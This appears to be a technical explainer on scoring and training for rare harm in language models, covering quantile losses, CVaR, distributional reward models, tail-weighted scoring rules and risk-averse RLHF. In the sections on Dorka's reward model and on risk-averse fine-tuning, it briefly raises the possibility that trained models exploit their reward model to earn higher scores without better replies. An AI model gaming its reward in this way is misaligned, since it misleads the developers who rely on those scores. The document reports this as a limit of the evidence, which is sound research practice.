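Many safety datasets record only whether a reply was harmful. If harm has probability *p*, the label is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the expected pinball loss of a prediction *q* between 0 and 1 is

*pu*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)*q*

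The expected loss is a straight line in *q* with slope 1 − *u* − *p*, so the best prediction is always either 0 or 1. At the 99% level, it is 0 if the probability of harm is below 1% and 1 if the probability is higher.

| Probability of harm | Best prediction under squared error | Best prediction under pinball loss, 99% level |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 0.9% | 0.009 | 0 |
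| 1.1% | 0.011 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

The first two rows differ in risk by a factor of 9,000, but their quantile is the same. With yes-or-no labels, the ordinary squared-error loss is more informative than the quantile loss because it recovers the probability. *RiskPO* (2025), a method for training language models on questions with checkable answers, also faces this limit of yes-or-no labels, since right-or-wrong feedback on a single question contains very little information about a distribution.

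Graded severity scores solve the problem if the grades are fine enough, though a judge with five levels still allows only five quantile values. Alternatively, a developer can sample many replies to each prompt and use the share that are harmful as the label. The quantile then describes how elicitation probabilities vary among similar prompts. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind for models that judge unfinished solutions to maths problems. The baseline predicts 11 quantiles and is trained on observed success rates instead of single successes and failures.

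Those rates are noisy when there are few samples. With 20 replies per prompt, a prompt with a 1% elicitation probability will produce no harmful replies 82% of the time.

### Training on quantiles estimated from few samples

Noise in the labels can also bias the predictor. Suppose a developer draws *M* replies to each prompt, estimates the 90% quantile of their scores, and trains a predictor on those estimates with the pinball loss at the 90% level. Because this applies the 90% level twice, the predictor learns the 90% quantile of the estimates, which is too high because nine out of ten estimates fall below it.

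Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, worked out the size of the error:

learned quantile ≈ true quantile + *z*(*u*) × √(*u*(1 − *u*)/*M*) / *f*

Here *z*(*u*) is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.28 for 90%), and *f* is the density of scores near the true quantile. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, *f* is 1 and the true 90% quantile is 0.90. With 100 replies per prompt, the predictor would learn about 0.94, which only 6% of replies exceed instead of 10%. With 400 replies, it would learn about 0.92.

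Estimates below the median are biased downward, so the predicted range is too wide at both ends. This errs on the side of caution both for harm scores, where the high tail is bad, and for rewards, where the low tail is bad. But the error is larger where scores are sparse or there are few samples, so it can also change which prompts look worst.

A developer who still has the individual scores can avoid the problem by applying the pinball loss to each one. If only the estimated quantiles are available, Zhu and colleagues recommend absolute or squared error, which targets the middle of the estimates instead of their upper end. They tested the options on a language model that predicted the range of prices for an Airbnb listing from its description. Some listings had only four observed prices, from which they interpolated 99 quantiles.

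| Loss | Average percentage error | Relative width of 95% intervals | Skill score for the whole distribution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, on estimated quantiles | 32.7 | 151.3 | 0.533 |
| Absolute error, on estimated quantiles | 26.6 | 3.6 | 0.468 |

Absolute error gave more accurate quantiles and far narrower intervals. But a narrower interval is better only if it still contains the right share of outcomes, which width doesn't measure. The pinball loss did better on the skill score. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the score itself, which averages pinball losses over many quantile levels and so favors models trained on them.

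The proof that absolute error finds the right quantile assumes many samples and a smooth distribution, and often neither holds when harm is rare. Suppose replies to a certain kind of prompt have a harm score of 1 in 2% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the true 99% quantile is 1. With 20 replies per prompt, about two thirds of the prompts would have no harmful replies, so their estimated quantile would be 0. A predictor trained with absolute error would learn the median of these estimates, which is 0, even though the true quantile is 1.

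### Turning CVaR into a minimisation

A developer who also cares how bad the tail is can train on CVaR, the average over the worst share of cases. This looks awkward. The definition requires sorting all the cases to find where the tail begins, and every change to the model moves that point. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way round the sorting while working on investment portfolios:

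worst-*s* CVaR = the minimum over *t* of [ *t* + (1/*s*) × average of max(X − *t*, 0) ]

The variable *t* is a trial threshold, and max(X − *t*, 0) is the amount by which a score exceeds it. For the ten scores and the worst 15%, the expression in brackets takes these values:

| Threshold *t* | Average excess over *t* | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 1.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 1.000 |
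| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.867 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The minimum is 0.867. Sorting the cases and averaging the worst 15% gives the same answer, because 15% of ten cases is one and a half cases, and (1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6)/1.5 = 0.867.

The best threshold is 0.6, which is also the prediction that minimised the pinball loss at the 85% level. This is no coincidence. With *u* = 1 − *s*, a little algebra shows that the expression equals

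mean of X + (average pinball loss at *t*)/*s*

In the example, 0.18 + 0.103/0.15 = 0.867. A single minimisation therefore gives both the quantile, which is the position of the minimum, and the CVaR, which is its height. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe the method as calculating value at risk and optimising CVaR at the same time.

In machine learning, X is the model's loss on each training example, and the training program adjusts *t* together with the model's parameters. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) uses this method to train classifiers that should keep working under most small random changes to their input. For any fixed model, the expression is convex in *t*, so a search for the threshold can't get stuck in a false minimum. The expression isn't convex in a neural network's parameters.

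### The worst average over reweighted data

The worst-*s* CVaR can also be described without a threshold, as the highest average loss an opponent can produce by changing how much each of *m* training examples counts. The weights must still add up to 1, and no example may count more than 1/*s* times its usual weight of 1/*m*. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) gives this description.

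For the worst 15% of ten scores, the cap is 1/(0.15 × 10), or about 0.667. The opponent puts 0.667 on the score of 1.0, the remaining 0.333 on the score of 0.6 and nothing on the rest, so the weighted average is again 0.867.

Under this view, the worst-5% CVaR measured across the training distribution is also an upper bound on the average loss in deployment, provided no kind of request becomes more than 20 times as common as it was in training. A tenfold rise in one kind of request after a news story would meet this condition. The bound can't cover kinds of request that were absent from training, because 20 times a frequency of zero is still zero.

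The weights also make training on CVaR slow. An example below the threshold has a weight of zero, so it doesn't change the model. Training usually processes examples in batches, and in a batch of 64, only about three belong to the worst 5%. For the worst 1%, about half of all such batches contain no tail examples. The computer still has to run the model on every example to find the ones in the tail.

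The few examples that count have 1/*s* times their usual influence, so each adjustment depends heavily on which cases the batch happened to include. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives a guarantee for the threshold method on convex problems, but the number of steps in that guarantee grows with 1/*s*². Going from the worst 10% to the worst 1% multiplies that number by 100. Scoring mistakes also gain influence, so a harmless reply wrongly rated as terrible can count 20 times as much in training on the worst 5% as in ordinary training.

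Sorting each batch and training on its worst few examples underestimates the true CVaR on average, and the error is larger for smaller batches. In a batch of one, the worst 5% is that one example, so the program would minimise the ordinary mean.

### Reward models that predict several quantiles

A standard reward model gives each reply a single score. If half of a reply's readers would love it and half would find it offensive, the score lands somewhere in the middle, just like the score of a reply that everyone finds acceptable. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) presents a reward model that predicts a range of scores instead.

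The design has two stages. In the first, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, which Dorka left unchanged, converts the prompt and reply into a list of numbers. Separate linear formulas use these numbers to predict 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness, truthfulness and safety. Dorka trained each of the 361 formulas with the pinball loss on up to 60,000 rated replies. In the second stage, a small network weights the attributes based on the prompt alone. It trains on pairs of replies, with a loss that pushes the average predicted reward of the preferred reply above that of the other. The final 5% quantile is the weighted sum of the 19 attributes' 5% quantiles, and the other levels are calculated the same way.

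Adding quantiles in this way is correct for a total score only if the attributes rise and fall together. Suppose a reply is equally likely to score 0 or 1 on helpfulness, and its safety score is 1 when helpfulness is 0 and 0 when helpfulness is 1. With equal weights, its total would always be 0.5, but the formula would give a spread from 0 to 1.

The limit on yes-or-no labels also applies to the safety attribute, because its data record only whether a reply is safe. The lowest of its 19 quantiles is 5%, so the extra outputs add no information about risks rarer than that. Ideal predictions would be identical for a reply that is certainly safe and one with a 4% chance of being unsafe.

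To make use of the low quantiles in RLHF, Dorka replaced the average reward with a utility that falls steeply as rewards get worse:

utility = average of −exp(−λ*r*)

Here *r* runs over the predicted quantiles, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on low ones. A reply with a guaranteed reward of 0.5 has the same average reward as one with an even chance of 0.1 or 0.9. With λ = 5, however, their utilities are −0.08 and −0.31, so the second, more divisive reply is worth only as much as a guaranteed reward of about 0.24. Training a language model on this utility therefore discourages replies that some raters would hate.

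Dorka trained two versions of Llama-3 8B on the same conversations, one with the average reward and one with the utility. The second had higher predicted quantiles at every level from 5% to 25% and about the same average reward. Dorka concludes that it produces fewer extremely bad responses, but the evidence is indirect. The reward model that supplied the training signal was also used to evaluate the results, so the second version may partly have learned to exploit that model's low quantiles. The quantiles also describe how ratings of one reply might vary, not how replies vary from one another. A reply that everyone agrees is terrible has a narrow range of ratings, and a few such replies could remain even if the typical 5% quantile rises.

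The quantile model was only slightly better at picking the better of two replies than ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute. It scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, against ArmoRM's 90.8. On the benchmark's safety questions, it scored slightly lower than ArmoRM, 91.1 against 92.2.

### Later designs

Researchers have since used predicted quantiles in other parts of training. *DVPO* (2025) uses them in the value model, which estimates how much reward to expect during reinforcement learning. Its loss gives extra weight to low quantiles and includes a CVaR term. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance between quantiles to decide how far to trust a reward. Its reward model learns evenly spaced quantiles with the pinball loss and takes the median as the reward. The method then uses held-out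 ratings to choose an interval around the median that should contain the true rating 90% of the time.

The interval matters because of how a popular training method, GRPO, works. It draws several replies to one prompt and encourages those that score above the group's average. Pan and colleagues give an example in which a request for a brief tip gets one useful reply with a reward of 8 and one padded, repetitive reply with a mistaken reward of 20. The group average is 9, so training would discourage the useful reply and strongly encourage the padded one. They multiply each reply's influence by

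signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the noise variance comes from the width of the reply's interval, and the signal variance is what remains of the group's spread after subtracting the average noise. If the reward model is very unsure about the padded reply, its influence drops to almost nothing. The useful reply would still be slightly discouraged, though, because the mistaken 20 remains in the group average.

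This weighting reduces the influence of every uncertain reply, including those with low rewards. Training would therefore discourage a reply that might be dangerous less than one that is certainly mediocre, a drawback for preventing severe harm that Dorka's utility doesn't share.

Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on human ratings of severity in a safety dataset. On the half of the replies where its predictions were most certain, its mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the best alternative. Each method was scored on its own most certain half, so the two figures cover different replies, and neither covers the less certain half, which probably contains the hardest cases. Pan and colleagues tested only how well the model predicts ratings and left the effect on reinforcement learning to future work.

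In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) abandon the fixed set of quantiles. They argue that separately predicted quantiles can cross, with the 10% quantile above the 20%, and that predictions in the tails are unstable. A developer can easily fix crossing by sorting the predictions. When Zhu and colleagues did this for Airbnb prices, the average error fell slightly. Instability in the tails is harder to fix because so few examples lie there.

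Their model refines random noise step by step into a possible reward. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 draws from a distribution that can have any shape. Its average score over six benchmark results was 66.2, against 64.1 for a later version of Dorka's model. The lead comes entirely from one benchmark, where the new model scored 78.0 and Dorka's 61.1. Without it, Dorka's model would lead 64.7 to 63.9. The new design also doesn't solve the problem of the tails, because the worst 5% of 32 draws is fewer than two draws.

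Wang and colleagues also tested two uses of the spread in predicted rewards. Choosing the best of 32 replies by the average reward minus 0.4 standard deviations, instead of the average alone, raised accuracy from 57.6% to 57.8%. Setting aside the 30% of comparisons the reward model was least sure about helped much more, raising its accuracy on pairs of replies that differed in harmlessness from 74.0% to 78.5%. A developer could send those comparisons to human raters, since they are the ones the reward model is most likely to get wrong.

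## How should predictions of rare harm be scored?

A developer can use predicted harm scores to decide which replies to block and which to send to a person for review. These decisions depend mostly on the most harmful cases. Testing a predictor on those cases alone can reveal a serious weakness, but it can also make a useless predictor look perfect.

### Errors hidden by a good average

Personality prediction shows what an average error can conceal. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. They then compared the resulting trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the person's real ones. For the trait called Openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for random draws from a published distribution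 of the population's scores. Splitting the people by their true scores gave a different picture:

| People, by true Openness score | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

We would expect this pattern if GPT-4 gave nearly everybody a high score. Two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, had an average error of only 0.47 without seeing any posts, so a low average error doesn't require any information about the person. The random draws were also an easy baseline to beat. If scores follow a normal distribution, random draws have about 41% more error on average than always predicting the mean.

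Averaging can hide a predictor's errors on rare harm even more easily. Model B's outputs score 1 in 2% of cases and 0 otherwise. A predictor that always answers 0.02 for this model has an average error of 0.039, but its error on the harmful outputs is 0.98.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Error on the extreme cases is a useful warning sign but a poor way to rank predictors. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and the model gives harmful replies to 30 of the 100 sensitive prompts and 9 of the 900 ordinary ones. The best available predictor gives the correct harm rate for each group, 30% and 1%, but can't identify in advance which individual replies will be harmful.

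| Predicted probability of harm | Mean squared error, all 1,000 replies | Mean squared error, 39 harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 for sensitive prompts, 0.01 for ordinary ones | 0.030 | 0.603 |
| 0.039 for every prompt | 0.037 | 0.924 |
| 1 for every prompt | 0.961 | 0 |

A predictor that always says "harmful" gets a perfect score if only the harmful replies are counted. Exactly 30% of the prompts that the best predictor rated at 0.30 produced harm, but it gave the harmful replies an average probability of only 0.23, which makes it look as if it badly underestimated the danger. This is because selecting only harmful replies picks out the cases where chance led to harm, which no predictor could have identified in advance.

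Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named this problem and showed that it also affects graded outcomes. In their simulation, a third of the variance in the outcome was predictable. A perfect forecaster reported the predictable part, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

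Those outcomes average about 2.06, but the perfect forecasts for them average only about 0.69, because most of what made the outcomes extreme was noise. The extremist's forecasts average 3.19, which is closer to 2.06. The problem disappears when outcomes are highly predictable. It is likely to be severe for sampled outputs, because even someone who knows that a prompt has a 1% chance of eliciting harm can't tell which samples will be harmful.

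The same mistake can produce absurd results with real data. Lerch and colleagues tested four economic models on the quarters with the highest US inflation, about a tenth of the total. All four seemed to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter.

### Weighting the harm instead of the cases

A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster optimises in expectation by reporting the true belief. Squared error on all cases is proper for a probability, but it stops being proper if harmful cases get extra weight. If harm has probability *p* and each harmful case counts *w* times, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is

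*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1% and *w* = 100, this is about 50%. Weighting harmful examples this heavily in training produces a predictor that greatly overstates the risk, unless the developer reverses the formula afterwards. Testing only on harmful cases is the limit in which harmless cases have no weight, and the best forecast is always 100%.

The solution is to keep every case and put the weight on levels of harm. Suppose the predictor gives a whole distribution of possible harm scores, where F(*z*) is the predicted probability that the score is at most *z*. For an actual score *y*, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

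∫ *w*(*z*) × (F(*z*) − 1[*y* ≤ *z*])² d*z*

where 1[*y* ≤ *z*] is 1 if the actual score is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. At each threshold *z*, this is the squared error of a probability forecast, and the integral adds up these errors. If *w*(*z*) is 1 above 0.8 and 0 below it, only predictions about scores above 0.8 matter. A harmless reply still counts, because a predictor that expected it to pass 0.8 pays for the false alarm.

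The censored likelihood score penalizes a predictor according to whether the harm score passes a chosen threshold. If it does, the penalty is −log of the density the predictor gave to that score. Otherwise, the penalty is −log of the probability the predictor gave to the score staying below the threshold.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, both scores put the perfect forecaster ahead of the extremist again. For the top 5% of the range, the weighted CRPS was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. But a forecaster who ignored all the evidence and gave the same distribution every time scored 0.019, almost the same as the perfect forecaster. The unweighted CRPS separated these two much more clearly, giving the perfect forecaster 0.46 and the other 0.57. In further simulations by Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores were not consistently better than unweighted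 ones at detecting the better of two forecasts. A developer may therefore do better to rank predictors on the unweighted score and use the weighted one to see where they differ.

A predictor that gives a single high quantile needs a different score. The pinball loss is suitable because predicting the true quantile minimises its expected value. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the 95% quantile is 1 for sensitive prompts and 0 for ordinary ones. Predicting these values gives an average loss of 0.012, compared with 0.037 for always predicting 0 and 0.048 for always predicting 1. The predictor that always predicts harm now comes last because the loss counts all 1,000 replies.

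Averaging the pinball loss over many high quantiles gives a quantile-weighted CRPS. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) considers it generally less useful than the threshold-weighted version, because it emphasizes part of each forecast rather than particular outcomes. For a very safe prompt, even the 99% quantile may be a trivial harm score, but errors in predicting it would still count toward the CRPS.

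### What record-breaking weather shows

Weather forecasting has recently had a dispute of this kind. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a physics-based model, HRES, with three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. HRES was generally best when scored on only the records that occurred. But when a threshold-weighted squared error was used on all cases, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer forecast ranges.

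The counts for heat records explain the reversal:

| Model | Share of actual records missed | Share of forecast records that didn't occur | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The AI models' training minimised average error, which discourages extreme forecasts. Scoring only the records that actually occurred hides HRES's false alarms, which made up 86% of its weighted error for heat. A further analysis assessed the forecasts' information and calibration separately. All the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained the least, and most of the differences in the weighted score came from calibration.

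The weighted squared error has a bias of its own. For a prediction *x*, an outcome *y* and a threshold *t*, it gives these penalties:

| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Both above *t* | (*x* − *y*)² |
| Miss (only *y* above *t*) | (*y* − *t*)² |
| False alarm (only *x* above *t*) | (*x* − *t*)² + 2(*x* − *t*)(*t* − *y*) |
| Neither above *t* | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 0.01 for predicting 0.4 when the harm score is 0.6, and 0.03 for predicting 0.6 when the score is 0.4. Biegert and colleagues warn that this three-to-one ratio comes from the formula and doesn't reflect how bad each error is in practice. A developer who thinks a missed harm is worse than a false alarm would want the larger penalty on underprediction.

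Another drawback for rare harm is that the score, though proper for predictions of the mean, treats all predictions below the threshold alike. Few prompts have a mean harm score above a high threshold, so a good predictor would almost never predict above it. The score would then barely distinguish that predictor from one that always predicted 0. Predicted probabilities or whole distributions are more informative.

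### Calibration among the cases predicted to be extreme

A developer can examine the tail safely by selecting cases by their predictions instead of their outcomes. If a predictor gives each of 200 prompts about a 30% probability of harm, roughly 60 should produce harm. A calibrated predictor passes this test on average, and one that overstates the risk fails it. But the test can't detect harm among prompts that the predictor rated as safe. The predictor that gave 0.039 to every prompt is also well calibrated, although it doesn't distinguish sensitive prompts from ordinary ones. The developer still needs a proper score on all the cases to detect that failure.

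Predictors of graded harm need a more detailed check. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, divide it into occurrence and severity. For a high threshold *t*, the occurrence ratio is

(share of outcomes above *t*) / (average predicted probability of exceeding *t*)

If a predictor gives 100,000 replies an average probability of 0.1% of scoring above 0.8, about 100 should score that high. If 300 do, the ratio of observed to predicted cases is 3, and the predictor understates how often severe harm occurs.

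The severity check compares the score of each of those 300 replies with the predictor's distribution for scores above 0.8. About a tenth of the scores should fall in the top tenth of what it predicted. If 40% do, the predictor understates how bad the severe cases are. A predictor can pass this check and still be wrong about how often severe cases occur, because multiplying every exceedance probability by ten leaves the predicted severity unchanged. The occurrence ratio is also incomplete, because it can equal 1 when a predictor assigns the risk to the wrong prompts.

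Ordinary calibration tests can miss these problems because extreme cases make up so little of the data. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) suggests adding a measure of tail miscalibration to the training loss. Scoring rules alone can't guarantee a correct tail, because a forecast's errors can be confined to levels so extreme that they hardly change its expected score. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail behaviour, and show that combining several rules doesn't solve the problem.

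### Scoring very small probabilities

Suppose the true probability of a failure is one in 1,000 and a predictor gives one in a billion. Over a billion requests, the prediction implies one failure, but about a million occur. Yet its expected squared error is only 0.000001 higher than a correct forecast's. Predicting 51% for an event with a probability of 50% adds a hundred times as much expected error.

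Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. They could do this because they had measured the true probabilities with billions of samples. Parulekar and Liu later designed the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, which stays finite when an estimate is zero. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *e*, the main options are:

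- Squared error: (*e* − *p*)²
- Log squared error: (log *e* − log *p*)²
- Itakura–Saito loss: *p*/*e* − log(*p*/*e*) − 1
- SPB loss: *p*^(α−2) × ∫ (*t* − *p*) / (*t* + ε)^α d*t*, with *t* running from *p* to *e*

The integral in the SPB loss adds up a penalty for every probability between the truth and the estimate, and the penalty per unit of probability is higher closer to zero. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The factor in front makes the loss depend almost entirely on the relative error, so a tenfold error counts about the same for a common event as for a rare one. Overestimates and underestimates count equally when the exponent α is 1.5, and underestimates count more when α is higher. When α is 2 and ε is 0, the SPB loss is identical to the Itakura–Saito loss.

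The next table applies each loss to an event with a true probability of one in a million. The SPB rows use the values of ε from Parulekar and Liu's experiments.

| Loss | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.00000000000081 | 0.000000000081 | 0.000000000001 |
| Log squared error | 5.3 | 5.3 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite |
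| SPB, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | About 1,100 |
| SPB, α = 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | About 3 million |

Squared error penalizes an estimate that is ten times too high much more than an estimate of zero, which is a bad incentive when the event is dangerous. Log squared error avoids this, but it isn't a proper score. Suppose a forecaster thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in a million. The chance of failure on the next request is then about one in 2,000. That estimate minimizes both the expected Itakura–Saito loss and the expected SPB loss without its leading factor. The estimate that minimizes expected log squared error is about one in 32,000, which understates the expected number of failures by a factor of 16. The full SPB loss has the same flaw when α is 1.5, because its leading factor then gives more weight to the lower rate.

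The penalty for an estimate of zero in the SPB loss depends heavily on ε, which the evaluator chooses. When α is 2, making ε ten times smaller makes the penalty about ten times larger. The penalty also varies with the event's probability. When α is 1.5, the penalty is about 1,100 for a one-in-a-million event but about 30 for a one-in-a-billion event.

The choice of α can reverse a ranking, as it did for Parulekar and Liu's splitting method, GA-AMLS, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). These are their average losses over eight prompt distributions:

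| Language model | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| Two layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

A few very low estimates can dominate these averages. For the two-layer model with α = 2, one prompt distribution of random hexadecimal characters accounts for 93% of GA-AMLS's average loss. Without that distribution, the near tie at α = 1.5 would become a clear lead for GA-AMLS, at about 19 against 52.

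GA-AMLS's lead is also less secure than it appears in the table, because the reference probabilities for the rarest events are noisy. When Parulekar and Liu removed the events with the fewest reference samples, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5, but it stayed ahead when they gave extra weight to the rarest of the remaining events.

The treatment of zeros may have changed another ranking. Wu and Hilton found that their two importance-sampling methods beat QLD, but those methods often gave estimates of zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is undefined. They therefore replaced each estimate *e* with *ae*ᶜ + *b* before scoring, and chose *a*, *b* and *c* using the true probabilities. This correction is impossible in real use, where the true probabilities are unknown. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, and at α = 1.5 the better importance-sampling method's average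 loss was three to eight times QLD's. They had also fixed a bug in QLD, so the correction for zeros may not explain the whole reversal.

For real harm, a developer can usually compare forecasts only with outcomes. The logarithmic score, which is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, then works better than squared error for small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives every output a one-in-1,000 chance of harm and another gives one in a billion. If a test of 1,000 outputs contains one harmful output, their total penalties are 7.9 and 20.7. If it contains none, the penalties are 1.0 and almost 0, so the more optimistic forecaster scores better. That will happen in 37% of such tests even if the true rate is one in 1,000. Lerch and colleagues found the same effect with weighted scores. When the threshold was higher than every outcome in the sample, the forecast with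 the thinner tail always scored better, even if it was wrong.

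## How are language models trained on their worst-rewarded responses?

A developer can use predicted harm scores to block bad replies, but training can also make the model less likely to write them. Ordinary RLHF adjusts a language model to maximise

average reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the starting model. To measure it, the training program divides each reply's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results over the trained model's replies. If the trained model has become eight times as likely to write a reply, the logarithm is about 2.1, and with β at 0.2 the penalty lowers the reply's reward by 0.42. The penalty keeps the model's replies close to the kind of text the reward model can judge.

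Risk-averse training replaces the average reward over all replies with CVaR, the average over only the lowest-rewarded ones. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 5, and another earns 6 in 90% of replies and −3 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 5.1, but its CVaR over the worst 20% of replies is 1.5. If both have drifted equally far from the starting model, ordinary RLHF favours the second model, while risk-averse training favours the first.

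### One training step

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, gave an early version of this method for language models. One step of their training has four parts:

1. The program draws 128 prompts, and the model writes one continuation of each.
2. A fixed reward model scores the continuations.
3. The program sorts them by score and keeps only the lowest.
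4. It updates the model on those alone, using PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm that limits the size of each change. It subtracts the drift penalty at every token and adjusts β to hold drift near a target.

A model trained only on its worst responses from the start would have few good ones to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model already trained on positive or non-toxic text, and they narrow the batch gradually. In their film-review task, the program keeps all 128 continuations for the first 30 of 194 steps, then drops more of the highest-rewarded ones at each step until only the worst 52 (40%) remain for about the last ten steps. Overall, it keeps about 73% of the continuations, so the training is much closer to ordinary RLHF than one would expect from a worst-40% objective.

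The update also differs from an exact CVaR update, which would penalise each selected reply according to how far it fell below the threshold. The program instead compares the selected replies' rewards with predicted rewards and rescales the differences to average about zero, so it discourages the worst of these replies and encourages the least bad.

### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-J

The main experiments used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on three tasks: continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, continuing Wikipedia comments without toxicity, and continuing passages from *RealToxicityPrompts* without toxicity. A smaller experiment used GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on the film reviews. Automatic classifiers supplied the rewards and scored the results. Higher scores are better.

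| Task and model | Hard prompts, RLHF | Hard prompts, risk-averse | All prompts, RLHF | All prompts, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | – |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| *RealToxicityPrompts*, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |

The GPT-2 results on hard prompts average three training runs, and the other results come from one run each. The gains on the two toxicity tasks are much larger than the variation between runs. For film reviews, the standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.51, so the gain is only about two standard errors. The GPT-J experiment is weaker evidence still, because memory limits forced a batch size of 8 and a time limit ended training after 70% of the data.

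"Hard prompts" are those the classifier scored lowest before the model wrote anything. The results are average scores for continuations of those prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst continuations were. The group is also fairly large. The cut-off was −2.5, and 1,822 of the 25,000 film-review test prompts scored below −2.8, so more than 7% of the prompts count as hard.

Risk-averse training also raised the average reward over all prompts, which is surprising because ordinary RLHF tries to maximise that average. Either the ordinary run had not finished improving, or the risk-averse model drifted further from its starting point. Some evidence supports the second explanation. On film reviews, GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds real, human-written text, was 44.3 after ordinary RLHF and 47.4 after risk-averse training. Comparing the two models at equal drift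 would show how much of the gain comes from concentrating on the tail.

The examples also show that a continuation can earn a higher reward without being more useful. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then ends with "The acting". The risk-averse model continues, "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier scores this well above the ordinary model's continuation, but a writer who wanted help finishing the review would not rate it that much higher.

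### Responses, prompts and readers

Papers on risk-averse training use "risk" for several different sources of uncertainty, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

| What varies | What the tail contains | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses to one prompt | Unlucky replies | Training and tests by Liu and colleagues |
| Prompts | Requests that usually get poor replies | Tests by Chaudhary and colleagues |
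| Prompts and responses together | The lowest scores in a mixed batch | Training by Chaudhary and colleagues |
| Readers | The groups who like a reply least | An option in the games of Horwitz and colleagues |
| Rival replies | The alternatives that most often beat a reply | The main games of Horwitz and colleagues |

Ranking responses to different prompts together can hide rare failures on prompts that usually get good responses. Suppose a fifth of the prompts are angry reviews whose continuations always score below −1, and a rare failure on a friendly prompt scores −0.5. The worst 20% of responses in a typical batch will be almost entirely continuations of angry reviews, so training will seldom use the failure.

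A tail defined within each prompt would include it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tail this way, computing a CVaR over the responses to each prompt and then averaging over prompts. That average can hide a few prompts with terrible responses, as it can in *RealToxicityPrompts*. The definition also gives every prompt a tail, so some of the training goes toward improving the lowest-rewarded responses to prompts that never produce harm.

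Dorka's quantiles describe disagreement between readers. Sampling more replies or prompts won't reveal this disagreement, so the developer has to record who gave each rating, or at least keep the ratings separate.

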